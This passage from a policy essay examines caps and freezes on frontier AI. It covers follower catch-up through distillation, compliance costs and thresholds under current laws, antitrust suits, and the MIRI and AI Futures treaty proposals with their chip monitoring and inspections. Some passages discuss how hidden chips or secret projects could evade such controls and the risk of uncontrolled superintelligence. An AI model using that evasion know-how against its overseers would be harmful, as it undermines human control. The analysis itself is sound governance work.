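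Benhabib and Spiegel's model of countries follows the same logic. The country that innovates fastest on its own eventually takes the lead and keeps it, pulling the others along like a "locomotive". A freeze cuts the leader's own innovation to zero, so any follower the law doesn't cover will eventually pass it if that follower innovates even a little on its own.

Their data on 78 countries from 1965 to 1985 suggest that countries further behind the leader depend on it more. The data clearly showed learning from the leader among the poorest third of countries but not among the richest third, where countries' own innovation seemed to matter more, though that estimate was less certain. If AI companies behave similarly, a developer only a few months behind would rely more on its own innovation than one that is years behind. But countries differ a great deal from companies, and no country in the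 data could query the leader's technology millions of times through an online service.

Very weak followers may not keep up at all. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) uses a variant of the equation in which copying becomes harder when the leader is far ahead. It estimates how much schooling a country needed in 1960 to keep pace with the United States in productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. A small AI company with few chips could be in the same position, unable to use methods designed for enormous training runs. If a cap stopped the leader from advancing, even slow progress would bring such a company closer.

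### Spillovers as a fixed head start

Help from the leader could also move a follower forward by a fixed amount without changing its long-run speed. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13.5 months behind on their own, and spillovers move them forward by 6.5 months. They would advance 15 points a year with or without the help, as long as their computing power and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate.

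Epoch AI thinks distillation probably lets a company reach broad abilities close to the frontier with several times less compute. If a company needs only a third of the compute for each model, each one can be better than it would otherwise have been, but its models may not improve any faster from year to year.

After a freeze, such a follower could use the leader's existing models to reach their level, but not to go beyond it. On its own, it would get there after 13.5 months. With those models, it might get there as early as seven months after the freeze. It would then stay near that level until its own progress would have been enough to reach it unaided, and advance at full speed from then on.

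The table shows how many months after the freeze a follower not covered by the law reaches each of three levels. The numbers for the half-dependent and fully dependent followers come from the catch-up equation.

| Level reached | No cap, or independent follower | Half-dependent | Fully dependent | Fixed head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's level at the freeze | 7 | 9.7 | Never quite | 7 to 13.5 |
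| 10 points higher | 15 | 26 | Never | 21.5 |
| 30 points higher | 31 | 58 | Never | 37.5 |

With a fixed head start, the freeze delays every stronger model by 6.5 months. For a half-dependent follower, the delay grows from 11 months at 10 points above the leader to 27 months at 30 points. If a cap is meant to postpone dangerous models everywhere, it therefore matters a great deal which description is correct.

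The steady lag of recent years can't settle this, because all the followers in the table had the same steady lag before the freeze. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute describes "a sort of equilibrium" in which Chinese companies reproduce frontier abilities within months, according to Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*.

Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model, in which each new technique comes into use after a fixed delay. With a seven-month delay, a follower would keep improving at the leader's earlier pace for seven months after a freeze, then stop because it had nothing left to copy. They found a fixed delay unrealistic because people adopt a technique sooner when it is more profitable.

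A real freeze would help to distinguish the possibilities. According to the catch-up equation, a dependent follower slows down from the first months, as the gap narrows. A follower with a fixed head start may not slow down until it is close to the leader. Observers who saw its fast progress before then might conclude that it had never needed help, even though it would pause later.

### Learning from models already on sale

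The main objection is that followers could learn for a long time from the models that leaders have already released. They would also still have published papers and the model outputs they have stored, and they may find new uses for those outputs. ChinaTalk mentions research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.

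Defenders of the dependence view reply that a company copying a model can at best match it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division not to distil outside models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, quoted by AI Under Heaven, he said distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" Claude that way. AI Under Heaven concludes that a slowdown in American research "may be no bad thing", because the United States is likely to stay ahead as long as Chinese companies feel pressure to imitate it.

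This reply applies only to overtaking. If the leader's current model already has a dangerous skill, followers can still acquire it by copying.

The case is also weaker in fields where a computer can check the answers. A follower can train its model on code and actions that an American model produced, then let it practise and reward it for passing tests. The tests show whether a program works, so the follower no longer needs the American model to judge it, and its own model could in principle become better than the one it copied. According to ChinaTalk, agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself, is where China has borrowed most and come closest to the United States. AI that can write software can also help to build its successor. AI Under Heaven therefore allows one exception to its conclusion, which is that China would never need to copy the United States again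 if a Chinese company managed to distil a system that could improve itself.

Chinese companies also invent things themselves, so *a* is not zero. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese models are "not excellent only because of distillation". DeepSeek, for example, developed an attention mechanism that makes models more efficient to run. Epoch AI nevertheless sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to innovate faster than the leaders, partly because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute. Together these points suggest that *a* is between zero and 15, a very wide range.

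The follower's own speed, a, may not be constant either. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that a follower must divide its researchers between imitation and innovation. In a simple version of their model, all of them imitate while the gap is large, because copying brings faster progress, and all switch to innovation once the gap falls below a certain size. A freeze would shrink the gap and so make that switch happen sooner. The follower's own speed, measured while copying was still the faster route, would then understate what it could do later. If the half-dependent follower in the example raised its own speed from 7.5 to 12 points a year, each further 10 points would take 10 months instead of 16.

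Zhang's order could be an early case of such a switch, made without any cap. But ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, and The Information reported that the new order was meant to avoid angering the White House.

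## The case that a cap shuts smaller developers out

Smaller companies under the same law as the leaders worry more about losing the right to compete than about losing someone to learn from. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, several of them objected that a slowdown would protect the companies asking for it. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, collected their objections.

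Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Toronto AI company Cohere, said that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". He thinks it would lock in the advantage of the few labs that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He expects that in a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". The AI company Perplexity recommended being sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position.

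Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said that once powerful companies lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on quality or service and must either sell themselves to an incumbent or go out of business.

Cohere and the Institute compete with the leaders, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, just as the leaders have one in the opposite argument. The critics also combine three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others: a freeze might preserve today's ranking, complying with safety rules might be harder for small firms to afford, and the leaders might help write the rules.

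### Freezing today's ranking

Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears that a freeze would keep that gap in place just as both companies prepare to go public. Whether he is right depends on what the law freezes.

A law that bans everyone from training new models would keep the gap as it is, while a capability ceiling would still let followers catch up, or even overtake the leader if the ceiling limits only the leader. Bellamy's fear fits a ban on all new training better than it fits a ceiling. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed something close to such a ban. According to WKAR, she wants the United States and China to negotiate a halt to the training and release of new models until both can ensure that people stay in control of the strongest AI.

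A limit on research compute can also preserve the ranking of developers. Suppose the leader uses 100,000 chips for research and the follower uses 10,000. If the law lets each developer expand by 20% a year, the leader will still have ten times as many chips after ten years. If the law instead lets every developer use up to 100,000, the follower can catch up as soon as it can pay for them. Limits based on each company's present use would preserve today's ranking by law, though lawmakers may be tempted by them because nobody would have to switch anything off.

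Even a follower with an equally good model may struggle to win customers. A business that has built its software around one model has to retest everything before it switches to another. If switching costs $50,000 and the new model saves $20,000 a year, the business saves money only if it uses the new model for more than two and a half years. Normally a follower could overcome this reluctance by offering a better model. Under a cap, it can match the leader's model but not beat it, so it has to win customers on price, speed or service.

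### Raising rivals' costs

A cap far above a follower's current models could still hurt the follower if the law also required licences, audits or tighter security. The cost of meeting these requirements depends more on the model than on the number of customers, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a large company might welcome a burden of this kind. A company that tries to drive out rivals by selling below cost loses money first and may not recover it later. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, it can benefit immediately, because they have to sell less or charge more. It can even benefit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

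For example, suppose a leader sells 100 million units of AI work a year at $10 each. Each unit costs $8 to supply, so the leader makes a profit of $200 million. A smaller rival sells 10 million units at the same price, but each costs $9.50 to supply, so it makes a profit of $5 million.

A new law requires each company to spend $20 million a year on audits and security. This adds 20 cents to the leader's cost per unit and $2 to the rival's. The rival would now lose $15 million a year, so it closes. The leader raises its price to $10.50 and sells 105 million units, since most of the rival's customers come over but some people stop buying. Its profit is

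105 million × ($10.50 − $8) − $20 million = $242.5 million.

The leader has paid $20 million to comply with the law and is still $42.5 million better off.

This works only if the customers have no other supplier. Suppose a foreign company not covered by the law takes over the rival's customers at $10 a unit. The leader can't raise its price, so its profit falls to $180 million. The same happens if the law exempts the small rival, which then stays in business and keeps its $5 million.

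| | Leader's profit | Small rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | $200 million | $5 million |
| Law covers both, customers have no alternative | $242.5 million | Closed |
| Law covers both, an outsider takes the rival's customers | $180 million | Closed |
| Law exempts the small rival | $180 million | $5 million |

A leader that wants to use regulation against its smaller competitors therefore needs a law that covers them and leaves customers few alternatives.

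### Whom the existing laws cover

No existing law caps frontier models, but several have trigger thresholds, which show how lawmakers have treated smaller developers so far.

| Law | Start | Compute threshold | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | Any developer above the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers above it with revenue over $500 million |
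| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers above it with revenue over $500 million |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers above it with revenue over $500 million |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones and has no revenue test. The EU presumes that a model above it poses systemic risks, although the developer may argue otherwise. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks if it judges the model similarly capable.

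The three American laws are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will want to operate in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models can be accessed by users in those states. A Chinese or Emirati company with a large enough model would therefore have duties too, though a state may find it hard to punish a foreign company that only publishes weights.

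The amended RAISE bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, sorts developers into two groups. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer". With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short report that gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, and it may not make misleading claims about catastrophic risks.

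A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also write and follow a public safety framework, review it every year and explain how it uses outside assessors. Every three months or so, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models.

The framework has to cover the security of *unreleased* weights, so an open-weight developer can publish its model without breaking that rule. But a licence that required developers to keep their weights secret would end the open-weight business above the threshold, however little the licence cost.

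Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 is below the American threshold, though above the European one. A follower could build a model as strong as GPT-5 and have no duties under the three state laws.

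### Distilled models

A distilled model can be much cheaper to train than the model it was distilled from, so a compute threshold may miss it. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of the RAISE Act addressed this by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a startup that had spent $10 million on one distilled model would have been exempt.

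The RAISE Act's amended definitions no longer mention distillation. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York adopted California's definition of covered models. A developer now has to count the compute from its original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition does not add the compute used to train a stronger model whose answers the developer used. On the natural reading, a distilled model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

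The definition of a frontier developer leads to a similar result for a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. To qualify, the company itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. If the original developer used 2 × 10^26 and the company adds 10^24, the company is at 1% of the threshold.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the same way of counting in Illinois. The preamble to the EU AI Act is slightly broader, because it also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. A distilled model's total would therefore include the computation used to produce the stronger model's answers, but that is usually much less than the computation needed to train a frontier model.

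These rules favour followers over leaders. A leader pays to discover new abilities and to meet the safety duties that come with a very large training run, while a follower that distils the leader's model can avoid both expenses. If the leaders wanted the state laws to hold back cheaper competitors, the laws serve that aim poorly in this respect.

### What compliance costs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has roughly estimated what safety testing would cost the largest developers. He thinks METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do similar work itself. If training GPT-6 costs $25 billion or more, testing adds at most about 0.1% to that cost.

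People at AI labs told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He expects the next round of demands, for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, to add perhaps another 1%. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to get an outside audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

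Alexander uses these figures to argue that safety rules would barely change the race with China. If American companies can train a model ten times as large as China's best, an extra cost of 2% would reduce that lead to about 9.8 times. This is a good answer to Mike Johnson's warning about regulation in general, but it doesn't answer Frosst, because a cost that is tiny for OpenAI may be large for Cohere.

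The same $25 million would be 2.5% of a $1 billion training budget and 25% of a $100 million one. A small developer probably wouldn't need to spend that much, since it could pay a specialist that tests models for many companies. But companies can't share a delay as easily. If a startup has enough cash for twelve months and has to wait 90 days for permission to sell its new model, it loses a quarter of the time it has to find customers.

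The burden on smaller developers depends heavily on how much of the 1% is a fixed cost. For a $25 billion training run, 1% is $250 million, which, if fixed, would consume half the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million. The burden would be far smaller if staff and paperwork grow with the company, as they probably do to a large extent. Alexander's estimate was meant for the largest companies, so it doesn't show how much of the cost is fixed.

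New York's law also charges large frontier developers fees to fund the office that supervises them, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a website that follows legislation. The fees can't push out small developers because only large ones pay them. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and would be negligible for OpenAI.

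Alexander does think regulation can crush small organisations when it covers using AI rather than developing it. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions would have to assess every year whether it discriminates. He fears that some startups would never get going, and that in some markets one big company with good lawyers would become the safe choice for everyone. This is the critics' argument about fixed costs, but it concerns a kind of law that has little to do with capping frontier models.

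### A barrier at the point where a follower becomes a rival

Defenders of the American laws can reply that the laws place almost no burden on companies trying to catch up until those companies are large. A company with less than $500 million in revenue has only light duties even if it trains a very large model, and a company that trains only smaller models has none.

Critics can answer that this puts the barrier exactly where a follower would begin to threaten the leaders. Suppose a developer earns a 10% profit on its revenue, and the heavier duties would cost it $25 million a year. Just below $500 million in revenue, it makes $50 million. Just above, it makes $25 million. It needs revenue R such that

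0.10 × R − $25 million = $50 million,

which means $750 million, before it is as profitable as it was below the line. A company that grows by 20% a year would take more than two years to get from $500 million to $750 million. Its owners might prefer to stop growing, or to sell to a bigger company that already has auditors and a legal department. The second choice is the outcome Bedoya warned about.

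Successful AI companies, however, tend to grow much faster than that. A company whose revenue triples every year goes from $500 million to $750 million in less than five months. The heavier duties also depend on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million in 2027 first has them in 2028. By then its revenue might be $1.5 billion, and $25 million would be less than 2% of that. A barrier of this size could discourage a slow-growing specialist but probably not a new company that grows as fast as Anthropic has.

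Under the rule on affiliates, a lab with no income of its own counts as large if the company that controls it has more than $500 million in revenue. Alibaba's AI developers, for example, wouldn't count as small. An independent lab that sells itself to an incumbent loses its exemption but gains access to the incumbent's lawyers and auditors.

The compute threshold will catch more developers as chips get cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same run will cost about $35 million four years later. New York's original bill would have exempted such a run because it also required a compute cost above $100 million, but the final version has no cost test.

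Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. Many of the new models may come from the same large companies, and small developers whose models exceed 10^26 operations would have only the light duties unless lawmakers changed the revenue test.

The entry-cost argument is stronger against the EU's threshold. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and even a developer with no revenue would have the full duties. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add more than a third to the cost of training.

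A licence would be a much higher barrier than any of these laws. A company can pay for an audit or publish a safety framework without asking anyone's permission, but a regulator can refuse a licence or take a year to decide. Leaders that already had licences could keep selling in the meantime. A training-compute ceiling without a licence would not delay or block developers below the limit in this way, but someone would still have to check compliance, and small firms could bear the cost unless the government paid.

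### Who writes the rule

A rule can favour the leaders more if they help write it. For example, they could choose a security standard they already meet or set the threshold just above a competitor's current model. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss the common standards he proposes. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Neither plan guarantees that small developers can take part.

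China Daily made a similar objection on behalf of another excluded party. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the newspaper compared the proposed agreement to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

The history of the state laws gives this suspicion only limited support. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, according to News From The States. The Software & Information Industry Association objected that California's bill "risks stifling frontier model development". Large technology companies would be unlikely to fight laws they expected to protect them from competition. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 before it passed, but the endorsement alone isn't enough to establish why. A company can support a law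 because it thinks the law is right, because it already does what the law requires, or because its rivals will find compliance harder.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money. Fortune reports that the complaint focuses on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the statement that AI company employees signed in July.

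The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves that progress should be slower than it would be under competition, but not to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A cap that Congress enacted would therefore avoid their main objection, even if it slowed the same four companies just as much.

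SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge has since refused to let the company split off, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision was procedural and gives little indication of whether the companies broke the law.

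A recent ruling suggests how the subscribers' case could fail. A group of consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the deals, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). AI subscribers might similarly have to show that they would have got better models sooner. Anthropic's November delay to its next model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company announced the delay as its own policy, and a company may slow itself down without any agreement.

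The lawsuit also supports Frosst and Bellamy less than it seems to. The subscribers say that the leaders agreed to improve their products more slowly. Such an agreement would hurt customers but help competitors outside it, such as Cohere, by giving them more time to catch up. To harm Cohere, the leaders would have to slow it down too, for example through a law that binds everyone or a standard that customers insist on.

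On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Such an order would bind only those five companies, which are among the largest developers. Cohere, the Institute of Foundation Models and every developer in China could keep training.

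## The case that a cap works only if it binds everyone and tightens over time

A court order against five companies would do little for people who fear that a strong enough AI could kill everyone, since any other developer could still build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

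Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They conclude that a cap has to cover every country. If it limits the number of operations used in training, it also has to tighten over time, because training methods improve each year and the same number of operations then produces a stronger model.

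The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants a cap for every country. But it hopes many companies will catch up with the leaders, whereas the MIRI team sees every developer that approaches superintelligence as a threat.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft would prohibit anyone from using more than 10^24 FLOP in a training run. Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

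The upper limit is low. Training GPT-5 took about 66 times as much computation, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, and even DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, took three times as much. Companies could keep selling the models they have, but they couldn't train successors on the same scale. Further training of an existing model has a separate limit of 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit of 10^24. Many of them are open-weight, so the draft aims only to limit how much people improve them.

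These rules would favour whoever was ahead when the agreement began. OpenAI could keep serving GPT-5, while a follower without a model of that strength couldn't legally use as much compute to build one. It would have to use someone else's open-weight model or find a much more efficient method, which the agreement also tries to prevent. David Bellamy's fear that a freeze would lock in the present gap applies well to this design.

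A developer that wants to train in the middle band must show its code and data to the agreement's technical body and estimate how many operations the run will use. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

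It also tests these models to learn how much ability a given number of operations now produces. If the limits have become too loose, its director can change them at once, but an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

Finally, the draft would ban research into ways to make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train, to build better AI chips, or to spread a training run over many small sites that inspectors don't watch. Scientists could still develop AI for medical diagnosis or climate modelling.

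The 10^24 figure predates the MIRI draft. *Taking control* (2023) recommended it as a starting point for an adjustable global limit, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a similar moratorium into treaty language. Under the plan in *Taking control*, a single international institution would develop any models above the limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Neither leading developers nor their followers could then build such models themselves. The MIRI draft has no such institution, although its authors say one might be a condition for lifting the restrictions later.

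### Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes its recommendations for governments, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first is to buy time by avoiding an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The second is to make developers publish how they train their models and what happens on their research computers, though customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely, so that no company or government gets far ahead of everyone else.

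The fourth is to make the growth in computing power reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the old one. So if the deal breaks down, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built since it began.

He expects the third principle to follow from the first two, because followers catch up when leaders slow down and publish their methods. In the catch-up equation, Plan A reduces the leader's speed and raises *b*, the extra speed a follower gets for each point it is behind.

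Existing companies would keep training models, but in data centres that both countries could inspect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the rule as a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems of that level to work on making stronger ones safe. A follower then has years to reach a fixed ceiling, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.

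### One more rival, or one more danger

The MIRI team's attitude to followers makes sense if a single mistake by anyone could be fatal. Suppose each developer close to superintelligence has a 2% chance each year of building it, by accident or in defiance of the law. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer builds it is about 6% a year with three developers and about 33% with twenty, so helping seventeen followers catch up would be far too dangerous.

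Kokotajlo worries that if cheaper models don't catch up, the result could be "giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs", or by one president. In Plan A, several companies in several countries sell equivalent systems, so if one used its AI to manipulate elections, its competitors could expose or undercut it.

Scher and colleagues share this concern about power. They think that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They propose letting nobody build it for now, which would make the number of competitors matter much less.

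Plan A's defenders can question the 2% in the example. If inspections and guarded data centres reduced each developer's chance to 0.1% a year, twenty developers would have a combined chance of only 2% a year. The defenders could then accept more followers to avoid a monopoly. So the disagreement is largely about whether governments can supervise many developers of very strong AI.

The plans also differ on whether safety research needs human-level AI. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of work by humans alone would probably not be enough, so he wants help from AIs that can do research at a human level, which couldn't exist under a limit as low as MIRI's. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems may not be trustworthy or controllable, and that even if they are, they may not solve the problem quickly.

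### How fast the ceiling would have to fall

MIRI's limit counts operations, so its strictness depends on training methods. Let *g* be the factor by which better methods reduce the operations needed for a given ability each year. Cheaper chips don't count here, because they change the price of an operation and not the number. To hold ability constant, the ceiling after *t* years must be

10^24 / g^t.

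It falls to 10^22, the line below which developers originally needed no permission, when g^t = 100. That gives

t = ln 100 / ln g,

or about 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year and 2.6 years if they improve sixfold. Scher and colleagues use threefold, and other estimates vary.

| Years since the start | Ceiling at 3x a year (FLOP) | Ceiling at 6x a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
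| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The draft contains no such timetable; the technical body would decide when to lower the limit. The starting limit is low partly to leave some room for better methods. But if methods kept improving at the old rate, the body would have to lower the limit roughly as this table shows or accept stronger models.

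*Taking control* reassured small developers that the vast majority of AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP, but this becomes less reassuring each year as the ceiling falls. Under Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs less than $6,000, which a university department or a small firm can easily afford. When the agreement starts, they can do this without permission. If the ceiling falls threefold a year to keep up with progress, it will reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and they won't be able to do anything larger even with permission.

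They wouldn't have to settle for weaker models, however, because by then 10^22 operations would produce as good a model as 10^24 did at the start, for a hundredth of the price. Almost any small firm could afford to train the best new model the law permits, so the gap between newly trained models would nearly disappear. Only frontier models trained before the agreement would still be stronger.

Small developers would lose the freedom to work unsupervised. If the authority left the permission line at 10^22 operations, anyone could eventually train in secret a model that four years earlier would have required the largest legal run and two governments' approval. If the authority lowered the line as fast as the ceiling, the line would by then have reached 10^20 operations. A single H100 can perform that many in about 28 hours, so a doctoral student would need approval from American and Chinese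 inspectors before running one chip over a weekend.

The limit on hardware has the same problem. Under the MIRI draft, people may keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. In 2025 that many cost around $500,000, so very few individuals owned more. But with threefold progress a year, one chip could do the work of sixteen after two and a half years. With sixfold progress, that would take about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues say that home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

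This is their main reason for restricting research. If restrictions cut yearly progress to a factor of 1.2 (an invented figure), the ceiling would take about 25 years to fall to 10^22. Small developers would then keep most of their freedom, but scientists would face rules on what they may study. One big discovery could also undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress at once, according to an estimate they cite.

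### Finding the chips

A cap that binds everyone needs a way to catch cheats. Both plans rely on AI chips for this, because factories make them in few places and large data centres are hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that this work requires. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

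For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would have governments start with the largest sites, monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Satellite images can reveal the biggest by their size, heat and power lines. For the rest, investigators would have to use sales records, interviews and informants, to whom the agreement promises asylum. The draft agreement's main text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but its appendix allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, which seems more realistic.

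Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are used for. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a site with only slow cables can serve customers but can't easily train anything large. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the owner's declared work. If they still can't tell what a site is doing, the owner has to switch it off. Scher and colleagues think reliable remote monitoring is probably two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be on site until then.

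Inspecting an undeclared site is harder. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the agreement's Executive Council orders a visit. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and can act only if both agree, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also relies on each country's own spies and the threat of punishment. Members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware, even in countries that never signed.

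According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox write that the necessary monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

The ten-year estimate depends heavily on slow progress in methods. If methods improved threefold a year, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could do as much with them after 3.8 years as it could with all its chips at the start. For that to take a decade, methods would have to keep improving by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better methods, but it also calls for developers to publish what they find, and a secret project can read the publications too.

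Alexander accepts that the deal can't last forever. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, he writes, neither country can trust the other, because a few scattered machines would be enough to cheat. He therefore wants the world to finish its safety research within a few decades at most. The MIRI team sees the same problem as a reason to restrict AI research from the beginning.

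### Should researchers keep quiet?

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but point out that the United States has kept research on nuclear weapons secret since 1946. They also think the number of people to watch is manageable, with roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies and perhaps only hundreds who are critical to building frontier models. Governments could interview these researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

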